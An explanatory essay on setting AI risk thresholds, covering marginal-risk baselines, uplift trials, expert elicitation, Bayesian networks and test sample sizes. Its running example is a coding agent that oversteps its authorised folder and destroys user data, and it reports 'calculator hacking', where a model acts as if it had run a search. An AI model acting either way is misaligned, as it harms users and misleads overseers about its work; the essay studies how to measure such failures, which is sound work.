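Companies often judge a model by its marginal risk, which is how much it adds to the risk that would exist without it. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes this approach as generally sensible, and marginal risk as easier to measure than total risk. The difficulty is choosing the baseline, which could be human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model or a competitor's model.

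In a hypothetical case, the chance of a certain kind of attack is 1% a year without AI. Each new model raises it by half a percentage point, and companies accept an increase of up to one point.

| Models released | Chance of attack per year | Increase over models already available | Increase over a world without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.5 points | 1.0 point |
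| 3 | 2.5% | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 6 | 4.0% | 0.5 points | 3.0 points |

All six models pass when compared with the models already available, but the third fails when compared with a world without AI. Under the first method, the risk has quadrupled without any company breaking its rule. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in total risk. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that most frontier safety frameworks compare new models with existing AI, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about specifying which baseline they use.

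There is a reasonable case for the newer baseline, because withholding a model may prevent very little harm if criminals can already get the same help from a free one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes this argument for open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them. It proposes the most intensive evaluation for models that exceed the closed-weight frontier and lighter measures for models well below it. But as the frontier advances, a model with the same abilities would move from the most intensive evaluation to the lighter measures. Its developer also couldn't recall it after release if the comparison turned out to be wrong.

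OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline for biological and chemical help avoids some of this drift. Competitors can still affect a later decision, when OpenAI sets how strong its safeguards must be. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but a rival with the same rule could then relax its safeguards a little further too.

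Koessler and colleagues raise a similar worry about including competitors' expected releases in the baseline, since each company could then justify its own recklessness by predicting that others will be reckless. They prefer to measure marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, and want companies to state the increase in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. Reviewers could reasonably ask for both the increase in risk since before modern AI, to check against the tolerance, and the increase over current models, to show what holding back the new model would achieve.

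### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for them to show that they comply. Signatories must define the risk tiers described earlier and explain how they use them to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. They must include a safety margin for uncertainty and may go ahead with developing or releasing a model only if they find the risks acceptable.

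The Code lets signatories use other criteria where tiers don't suit a risk, but not for the four risks it names: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's public framework only summarises a fuller one the company keeps for the Code, so the missing tiers for manipulation may be in the fuller version.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, the thresholds they use to identify whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they review their assessments and safeguards before deployment. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident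 of certain kinds. OpenAI's version mentions only the deaths, although its wording doesn't exclude injuries.

Neither the EU Code nor California's law sets a maximum probability of harm. The EU Code at least requires companies to justify their criteria for accepting risk. In California, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a developer that breaks its own framework, but the law doesn't specify how strict the framework's thresholds must be.

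## Deriving a test threshold from the harm

A company that has stated how much harm it will accept can work backwards to a test threshold. It estimates how often the failure could happen and the probability of each step from the failure to the harm, except the step that the test measures. It then solves for the highest test result that keeps the harm within the stated limit.

Suppose the developer of the coding agent will accept ten serious losses a month, meaning losses of important data that the user can't get back. Users run 20 million sessions a month. In 5% of them, something about the task, such as a full disk, gives the agent an opportunity to reach outside the authorised folder. The developer has added a blocker, a program that checks each command before it runs and is meant to stop any that would change data outside the folder, but it misses 10% of those commands. When a command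 gets through, it causes a serious loss 1% of the time, because most users have a backup or didn't need the file.

| Step | Assumption | Number per month |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 20 million | 20,000,000 |
| The session offers an opportunity | 5% | 1,000,000 |
| The agent attempts an out-of-scope change | The rate the test measures | 1,000,000 × rate |
| The blocker misses it | 10% | 100,000 × rate |
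| The user suffers a serious loss | 1% | 1,000 × rate |

The last line must be no more than ten, so the rate can't exceed 1%. The developer can now fill in the blank field in the trace record, provided it writes the four assumptions next to the number.

The 1% limit applies only to sessions that offer an opportunity. Across all sessions, it equals one attempt in 2,000. If testers ran the agent on ordinary tasks and compared the result with 1%, they would be using a limit 20 times too lenient. The round number in the previous section, one task in 10,000, is five times stricter than this tolerance requires, and could have led the developer to hold back an acceptable agent.

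Ten losses a month is also an average. If the losses happen independently of one another, about 40% of months will have more than ten. A developer that wants to stay within ten in 95% of months should aim for an average of about six, which lowers the limit to roughly 0.6%.

### Which assumption matters most

The steps multiply, so doubling any one of the four assumptions halves the limit. The assumption that matters most is therefore the one that could be furthest from the truth. The table shows the effect of making each assumption worse by a plausible amount, though the ranges are invented.

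| Assumption | First estimate | Worse case | Limit in the worse case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions a month | 20 million | 30 million | 0.67% |
| Sessions offering an opportunity | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Commands the blocker misses | 10% | 50% | 0.2% |
| Missed commands causing serious loss | 1% | 3% | 0.33% |
| All four together | – | – | 0.02% |

The blocker has the largest effect. Developers tend to describe a blocker by what it catches, which makes it hard to see how sensitive the limit is to what it misses. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 95% halves the misses and so doubles the limit to 2%. If a fifth of users switch the blocker off, the overall miss rate rises from 10% to 28% and the limit falls to about 0.36%, without any change to the model or the blocker itself.

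The number of sessions is the easiest assumption to check, because the developer has the logs, but it also changes the fastest. If use doubles within six months, a model that was at the limit on release will cause twice the accepted harm. A rise in use should therefore be one of the triggers for reopening the trace record.

### When the agent and the blocker fail together

The calculation also assumes that the blocker misses 10% of the commands this agent attempts. That may be wrong even if the blocker missed 10% in its own tests.

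In the earlier case, a shortcut in the user's folder leads to the team's shared drive. The agent may treat the data as being inside the folder because of its path, and start tidying up. A blocker that reads the same path will make the same error. Suppose a tenth of the risky sessions contain a trap like this, and the blocker misses every command in those sessions and catches every command in the others. Its overall miss rate is 10%. If the agent's attempts are spread evenly over the million risky sessions, a rate of 1% still gives ten serious losses a month. If all 10,000 attempts come in the sessions with a trap, they all get through and cause 100 serious losses. To bring that back to ten, the limit would have to be 0.1%, the same as with no blocker.

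A developer can avoid guessing about the overlap by running the agent and the blocker together and counting only the changes that the agent attempts and the blocker fails to stop. With the other assumptions unchanged, at most 0.1% of risky sessions may end in such a change. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes many more test sessions than showing that it is below 1%, and the next section calculates how many. The developer should still record blocked attempts, because they show how much depends on the blocker.

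### The uplift limits for Claude Opus 4

For misuse, the test measures uplift, and the company must estimate how much more often an attacker would succeed as a result. Anthropic published thresholds of this kind in the system card for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic used them to judge whether the model needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it required for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them.

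Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group used only the internet, and other groups also used a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consultancy, scored the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic's threat analysis had indicated that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and five times or more would create significant additional risk.

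If the number of attempts stays the same, a model that makes attackers succeed 2.8 times as often adds 1.8 times the original risk, and one that makes them succeed five times as often adds four times. The upper limit therefore represents a little over twice as much added risk as the lower one. The absolute amount of added risk depends on how often attackers would try and succeed without the model. Anthropic's account of the trial gives neither that baseline nor the amount of harm it would accept, so an outsider can't repeat the derivation.

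| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70× |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53× |

Opus 4's result was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. Other evidence also suggested that the model might need ASL-3, including a score of 0.83 on a long automated task where Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as a sign that a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that company policy allows Anthropic to apply a stricter standard even when it isn't sure a model needs it.

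That caution was reasonable because the groups were small. If the ± figures are standard deviations across about nine people, the uplift could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8 to 3.6 times. If they are margins of error on the averages, the range is wider, from about 1.3 to 6.3 times. The lower limit falls inside both ranges.

A separate problem is that the upper limit, an uplift of five times, seems to have been impossible to reach. The uplift figures appear to be the assisted group's average divided by the control group's. The control group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only four times. Anthropic's alternative upper limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means the difference between the two averages, because that difference couldn't exceed 0.75. Anyone who sets a limit as a multiple should check that it can be reached given the control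 group's likely score.

Anthropic acknowledged that written plans are a much weaker proxy than real attempts, which also depend on hands-on skill, materials and persistence. It still applied a similar limit to the written test to be conservative, but this is conservative only if a model helps people more with plans than with carrying them out. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven developers and listed a trial of this kind only for Anthropic.

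### What has replaced the multiples

Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 no longer listed the acquisition trial among the ASL-3 tests, presumably because the company was already applying ASL-3 protections. The next threshold up concerned help to state weapons programmes. In the trial for that threshold, experts with PhDs had to write a difficult laboratory protocol. Anthropic registered two criteria in advance, which were an uplift of more than twofold or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18. Either result would be "an important signal of increasing model capabilities", which is a weaker claim than the earlier one about acceptable risk.

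The uplift was 1.97 times, with an average of 5.8 critical failures. An earlier trial of Opus 4 on the same kind of task found an uplift of 1.82 times, but its participants had two days instead of four. The extra time raised the control group's average from about 0.27 to about 0.34. If the new control group had scored 0.006 lower, the same assisted score would have crossed the limit.

Later results were mixed. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives an average of 6.6 critical failures for Claude Opus 4.6, worse than Opus 4.5, and 4.3 for Mythos Preview. The Mythos Preview figure would meet the second criterion if the scoring had not changed.

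In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic bases its decision on two thresholds that describe what a model can do, and on an overall judgement. The first threshold, CB-1, closely matches the old ASL-3 wording on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic finds it hard to be fully confident whether a model has crossed CB-1, and treats Mythos 5.1 as if it had. A model reaches the second, CB-2, if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon.

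To help judge whether a model has crossed CB-2, experts work with it on a catastrophic scenario and rate its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists gave a median rating of 2. Two of the chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. In another exercise, three teams of general biologists and two teams with relevant specialists used the model to plan a defence against a crop disease. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only experts would catch.

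These tests come closer than a knowledge quiz to measuring whether a model can replace an expert. But Anthropic doesn't convert the ratings into a probability of harm, so readers can't use them to infer how much risk it accepted. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that the decision depends on tests that require a lot of human work.

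### Using experts to connect scores with success

Automated tests are much cheaper to repeat than trials with people, but a benchmark score has no obvious meaning in terms of harm. One solution is to ask experts to supply the missing link. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this for cybercrime. Their scenario has six parts:

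1. the number of criminal groups that would attempt such an attack
2. the attempts each group makes in a year
3. the probability that a group gets into a large company's systems through targeted phishing emails
4. the probability that it then creates and installs working malware
5. the probability that it achieves its aim, such as stealing data or collecting a ransom
6. the damage from each successful attack

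Multiplying these parts together gives the expected damage per year, just as multiplying the coding agent's steps gave the number of serious losses. Murray and colleagues studied only the fourth part. Professional forecasters in an earlier study had estimated a 25% probability of success without a language model.

The researchers took five exercises from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges that lists the fastest human team's time for each. Those times ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours for the five exercises. For each exercise, cybersecurity experts estimated the criminals' chance of success with help from a model that could solve that exercise but nothing harder. Each expert wrote down a private estimate, compared it with those of their group, discussed the differences and revised it. The researchers then averaged the answers without pressing for agreement.

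The experts put the probability at 30–35% with the models available in early 2025, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest exercises. If nothing else in the scenario changed, a rise from 25% to 35% would mean 40% more successful attacks, and a rise from 25% to 65% would mean 160% more.

The experts worked in two groups, and for an exercise that took the fastest human team 42 minutes, their final estimates ranged from 35% to 45% in one group and from 27% to 28% in the other. The first group thought that many criminal groups have limited skills and would gain a lot from a model that solves hard technical problems. The second thought that isolated puzzles reveal little about real malware development, which involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use a model effectively.

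This disagreement would change a release threshold. Suppose a company accepts a 50% increase in successful attacks, which allows a success probability of up to 37.5%. A model whose hardest solved exercise is the 42-minute one would fail by the first group's average estimate of about 42%, but pass by the second group's estimate of about 28%. More hacking exercises wouldn't resolve this, because the experts disagree about how to interpret the results. Murray and colleagues recommend tests that are more like the real step, such as uplift trials.

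The study was a pilot, and its numbers are too rough to set a threshold. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers discarded two participants' answers because of misunderstandings. The workshop lasted two hours. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate with each exercise because the exercises came in order of difficulty. Others wanted details that the scenario left out, such as how well the company defends itself and how long the criminals have.

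### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can combine many estimates of this kind. It is a diagram with arrows to each variable from the things that influence it, and each variable has a probability for every combination of those influences. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses the hardest benchmark task that a model completes in a single attempt as the starting variable, which influences the variables for the different parts of an attack. Experts estimate the chance of success at each stage, assuming the attacker has completed the previous one. A computer then repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges to produce a spread of possible losses. One output is the expected annual loss if attackers had a model that could solve every task on the benchmark.

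Unlike simple multiplication, networks can also represent failures that share a cause. For the coding agent, an analyst would add a variable for whether the session contains a misleading path, with arrows from it to both the agent's mistake and the blocker's.

| | Share of risky sessions | Agent attempts an out-of-scope change | Blocker misses it | Changes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
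| Misleading path | 10% | 5.5% | 55% | 3.025% |
| Plain path | 90% | 0.5% | 5% | 0.025% |
| Weighted average | – | 1% | 10% | 0.325% |

The agent's 1% and the blocker's 10% are the same averages as before, but the two tend to fail in the same sessions. A change therefore gets through in more than three times as many risky sessions as the 0.1% found by multiplying the averages. The developer would see about 32 serious losses a month instead of ten.

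*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* recommends Bayesian networks partly because analysts can update them as evidence arrives. The paper describes a criminal with limited technical skills who, in early 2025, used an AI coding agent in a data extortion campaign against 17 organisations in a month. An analyst could use a case like that to raise the estimated success of unskilled attackers, and the network would update the expected losses. A company could then check whether a threshold set the year before still matched its risk tolerance.

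The result still depends on the numbers people put in. If one group of experts believes a benchmark score matters a great deal and another believes it hardly matters, analysts can use a network to report the full range or average the two, but they can't use it to determine which group is right.

### From test scores to the laboratory

Only observing people attempt the real task, or something close to it, can settle a disagreement of that kind. In biology, the question became pressing with the release of Claude Opus 4, when Ho and Berg (2025) asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* whether companies' tests measure the danger of amateurs developing weapons. A laboratory trial that summer partly answered the question.

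Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that stand in for parts of producing a virus. They were given goals but no instructions, and chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

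The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the group with models completed them (5.2%), as did five in the internet group (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial can't distinguish between quite different effects. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with models runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. Even if models had doubled the odds of success, a trial with these completion rates would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

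Other results suggest a modest benefit. The group with language models had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant among all the participants. When Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with language models was ahead on 21. After seeing the data, they also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models increase success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

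Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the trial's internet group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. Both figures were much too high. The predicted ratio, 2.25, is still within the trial's confidence interval, so they may have been less wrong about the uplift than about how hard the work is. Anyone who derived a threshold from their absolute figures would have assumed about five times as many successful novices as the trial produced.

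Participants could use several models, including Claude Opus 4, which had raised scores on written plans by a factor of 2.53 in Anthropic's trial. Access to these models made no clear difference to whether participants completed the core laboratory tasks. The two results are only loosely comparable, because the tasks differed and participants could choose any of the models. Still, the comparison supports Anthropic's view that a limit based on written plans was conservative for novices at the time.

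Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap between benchmarks and laboratory work. The first is that experts usually write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. If so, benchmarks would be a poor guide to the risk from novices. The second is that the participants may have used the models poorly. Four in ten never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. If they did use the models poorly, the trial may understate what a practised user could do.

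The trial did not measure the uplift from later models. Hong and colleagues warn against using its result as a worst-case estimate, since models improve, people get better at using them, and developers can connect them to tools that automate laboratory work. A reviewer in late 2026 who took 2.6 as the most that any model could help a novice would be applying a measurement of old models to new ones. The trial also did not cover experts or state programmes, which are the concern of the higher thresholds. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, steps that would make real success rarer, but they had only eight weeks, and a determined attacker might take longer.

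The internet group's results should stay useful for longer, because a later trial could reuse them as a baseline without AI if it kept the same tasks and conditions and recruited similar people. The uplift has to be measured again for each substantially better model, which is hard to do before a release. During the eight weeks of this trial, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1. Participants had about two weeks with GPT-5 and less than one week with Claude Opus 4.1.

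## How much testing a decision to release needs

Suppose testers run the coding agent through 400 sessions in which it has a chance to reach outside its authorised folder, and it tries to in two of them. The measured rate is 0.5%, half the 1% limit that follows from the developer's tolerance. But an agent with a true rate of 1.5% would make two or fewer attempts in about 6% of such tests, so the developer can't yet be confident that the agent is within the limit.

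The upper confidence bound is the number to compare with the limit. At 95% confidence, it is the highest true failure rate at which a result at least this good would still occur 5% of the time. For two failures in 400 sessions, the bound is about 1.6%, so the agent does not meet the limit.

### Why 299 runs

The simplest test allows no failures. An agent that fails in 1% of runs passes a test of *n* independent runs with probability 0.99ⁿ. Bringing that probability below 5% takes 299 runs, since log(0.05) / log(0.99) ≈ 298.07.

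Manufacturers use the same formula to decide how many items to inspect. In an example from Quality Digest, a manufacturer that inspects 59 items and finds no faults can be 95% confident that at least 95% of production is sound.

If the testers allow one failure, they have to add the probability of exactly one failure, which is *n* × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹. The total first falls below 5% at 473 runs.

When a test has no failures, the upper bound is about 3 divided by *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for a small rate *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. Doctors call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that a technique is safe because none of their patients has yet had a complication. By this rule, 300 clean runs rule out a rate above 1%, and 3,000 rule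 out a rate above 0.1%. The developer who tests the agent and its blocker together, with a limit of 0.1%, therefore needs about 3,000 clean sessions (2,995 by the exact formula).

Testers have to fix the number of runs and the permitted failures before they start. Suppose they plan 299 runs, see one failure, and decide to continue to 473 because a 473-run test allows one failure. An agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

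### What a small test costs

A test that permits no failures needs relatively few trials, but it holds back many acceptable models. The table shows how often agents with different true failure rates would pass three tests, each of which rules out a 1% failure rate at 95% confidence.

| True rate | 299 runs, no failures | 473 runs, at most 1 | 3,000 runs, at most 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% | Almost always |
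| 0.5% | 22% | 32% | 92% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 3.5% |
| 2% | Under 1% | Under 1% | Almost never |

An agent with a true rate of 0.5% is well within the limit, but the smallest test gives a false no-go 78% of the time. With 3,000 runs, that falls to 8%. If the developer expects a rate near 0.1%, 473 runs would probably be enough. If it expects 0.5%, it should run the 3,000-run test or expect to spend time investigating a nonexistent problem.

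### Runs that resemble one another

These figures assume that every run is independent. Suppose instead that 300 runs are 30 scenarios, each repeated ten times. An agent that safely handles a full disk once will probably do so again, so testers learn less from a repeat than from a new scenario.

Statisticians measure this resemblance with a correlation. It is 0 if two runs of one scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if runs of the same scenario always have the same result. To find the equivalent number of independent runs, testers divide the total number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1) × the correlation, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario. With ten runs each and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, so the 300 runs carry about as much information as 81 independent ones. If none failed, the upper bound is roughly 3.7%, well above the limit.

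The testers need more scenarios, because repeating the same 30 can never give them the equivalent of more than 100 independent runs (30 divided by 0.3). About 111 scenarios with ten runs each would be enough, as would 299 scenarios run once.

Testers also have to estimate the correlation from other data, such as tests of an earlier model, because a test with no failures gives no information about whether failures cluster.

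In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) looked at a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Allowing for this grouping made the standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in the average score, about three times larger, the same increase as cutting the number of questions to a ninth. When a model answers each question more than once, Miller recommends averaging the scores for each question and then calculating the uncertainty across questions.

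He also advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how much its answers vary, just to get steadier scores. Lowering it changes the behaviour being tested. This could be especially misleading for a rare failure, since at the lowest temperature the model gives only its most likely answer.

### Averages, retries and worst cases

An average rate works well for harm that adds up over ordinary use, such as lost files. The number of losses across ten million sessions is predictable, and it matters little which sessions they occur in.

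It doesn't suit an attacker who can try again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, show how much difference this makes. AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", in which a model that already has a foothold must complete a 32-step attack. AISI estimates the attack would take a person 20 hours.

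In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had succeeded in 6 of 10.

| Version | Completed | 95% interval for one attempt | At least one success in five, at the measured rate |
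|---|---|---|---|
| April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 83% |
| May | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | 99% |

The measured rate doubled, but the intervals overlap so much that ten attempts with each version can't show that the newer one is better. If both versions had a true rate of 45%, a gap at least this large would appear in about 26% of such comparisons. Detecting a difference between true rates of 30% and 60% in four comparisons out of five would take about 42 attempts with each version. AISI had other evidence of improvement, as the newer version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which the earlier one had failed to complete.

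A single run can change these figures substantially. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported 2 completions in 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while AISI's May post reported 3 in 10. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for this kind of analysis, two tests of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

Suppose a company's threshold was completing the attack in half of all attempts. The April version would have passed on its measured rate and the May version would have failed, but an attacker with five tries would probably have succeeded with either. At the low end of April's interval, ten tries would still give an even chance of success.

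The number of attempts to assume depends on the threat model. AISI's network had no active defenders, and setting off alerts had no consequences for the model. On a defended network, an attacker might lose access after the first failed attempt. Attempts may also all fail for the same reason, such as the model not knowing a technique, in which case retrying helps less than the formula implies.

A chat user can easily retry a request many times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful response. When the researchers collected 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. The number of tries also affected which models looked safer, so a company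 comparing two models on single answers could choose the one more likely to give a persistent user a harmful response.

When harm can't be undone, reviewers should look at the worst case as well as the average. An average failure rate of 0.5% across 30 scenarios could mean that the agent never fails in 29 of them but fails 15% of the time in the one involving the only copy of a company's records. Small changes of wording can also greatly change the failure rate. One request that Angell and colleagues tested had about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4, but the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings had a 19% chance. A worst-case figure therefore depends on how widely the testers searched, and they should report the extent of their search with it.

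### Weighing delay against harm

There is nothing special about 95% confidence. How sure a developer should be depends on what each kind of mistake costs.

Let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that a model's risk is unacceptable. Let C_harm be the average cost of a false go and C_delay the cost of a false no-go. Releasing the model has an expected cost of *p* × C_harm, and holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_delay. Release is the cheaper choice when the first is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

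*p* < C_delay / (C_delay + C_harm)

If a needless delay costs $1 million and a false go costs $19 million, the developer should release the model only if *p* is below 5%.

This 5% is different from the 5% in a confidence test, which is how often a model at the limit would pass. To get *p*, the developer also has to estimate how likely the model was to be bad before the test. Suppose the developer thinks, judging by earlier versions, that there is a 30% chance the agent's rate is 2% and a 70% chance it is 0.5%, and then runs 299 independent sessions. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the agent's rate is 2%, and the last two columns apply the cost rule with different costs.

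| Failures in 299 runs | Probability that the rate is 2% | Counting all costs (limit 5%) | Counting only the developer's costs (limit 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | Release | Release |
| 1 | 1.8% | Release | Release |
| 2 | 7% | Hold | Release |
| 3 | 23% | Hold | Hold |

With one failure, the agent fails the confidence test but passes the cost rule, because the cost rule takes into account the developer's fairly good reason to expect an acceptable agent. This helps if the reason is sound, but a developer that wants to release could justify doing so after more failures by choosing a more optimistic starting estimate.

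The last column shows what happens when the decision-maker doesn't bear all the costs. Lost data mostly costs users, while a delay mostly costs the developer, which loses sales and falls behind competitors, although users also wait longer for a useful product. If refunds and lost customers would cost the developer only $4 million of the $19 million, its own limit is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%, and it releases the agent after two failures. The gap between this limit and one based on all the costs would be wider if the model helped someone make a biological weapon, whose victims may never have used the model. Legal liability can narrow the gap by making the developer pay for more of the harm.

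The rule is hardest to apply to catastrophes. C_harm is the average cost of releasing an unacceptable model, and most such models might never cause a disaster. If one had a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, C_harm would be $1 billion, and with a $50 million delay the limit on *p* would be just under 5%. If the chance were 10%, the limit would be about 0.5%. Nobody can currently say which probability is right, so for these harms the rule is more useful for exposing a company's assumptions than for making its decision. It also leaves out a reviewer's usual options of testing further or releasing the model to fewer people.

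### Successive checkpoints and many gates

A developer often tests several checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training. A checkpoint exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the developer tests ten such checkpoints and releases whichever passes, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

One remedy is to divide the permitted 5% among the ten tests. Each test then has to rule out the limit at 99.5% confidence, which takes 528 clean runs instead of 299. The developer should also keep some scenarios hidden from the people training the model. Otherwise they may fix the agent's behaviour only in the test scenarios, and it will pass without being safer elsewhere.

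A developer should test the version it plans to release rather than rely on results from one early checkpoint. AISI noted after its May tests that its estimates can change meaningfully with later versions of the same model.

Testing for many harms at once has the opposite effect. Suppose a model must pass 20 tests, and an acceptable model passes each one 95% of the time. If the results are independent, it passes all 20 only 36% of the time. But a model that exceeds one limit still has to pass the test for that limit, and its chance of doing so stays at 5% or less. Adding gates therefore requires larger tests, so that acceptable models don't fail by chance, but the confidence required at each gate can stay the same.

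Reviewers can also be too cautious when they combine estimates. Multiplying the upper bound on the agent's rate by the upper bound on the blocker's miss rate assumes bad luck in both tests. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes this criticism of the rule of three, noting that the combined result is more pessimistic than the stated 5% implies. Testing the agent and blocker together avoids the problem because it needs only one bound.

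### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A failure that happens once in ten million conversations could still happen every day with a popular model. Ruling it out would take 30 million test runs without that failure, by the rule of three.

Replaying real conversations provides part of the testing that a decision to release needs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Staff take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, have the new model write the next reply, and count how often it misbehaves. OpenAI now uses the results in its safety reviews before release.

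For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003% (one conversation in 33,000) or more. Their later audit found none. When the rate of a known misbehaviour changed by at least 1.5 times between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. For some kinds of disallowed content, OpenAI also had test prompts chosen because earlier models had failed on them. In those categories, predictions from the simulation were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions from the prompts.

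The simulation predicted the rates themselves less well. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate on average than assuming that the rates had not changed since the previous model. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, so more runs would not have corrected them.

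Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it even once is about 10%.

Another option is to extrapolate from a small test set. A request that has never produced a harmful answer still has some probability of producing one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate that probability for each request in the set and look at how the highest values grow as the set gets larger.

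Suppose the riskiest request in a typical hundred has a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest in a thousand has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 10,000 has a chance of about one in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one in 60. Jones and colleagues fit this kind of curve to the ten highest values in the test set and extend it.

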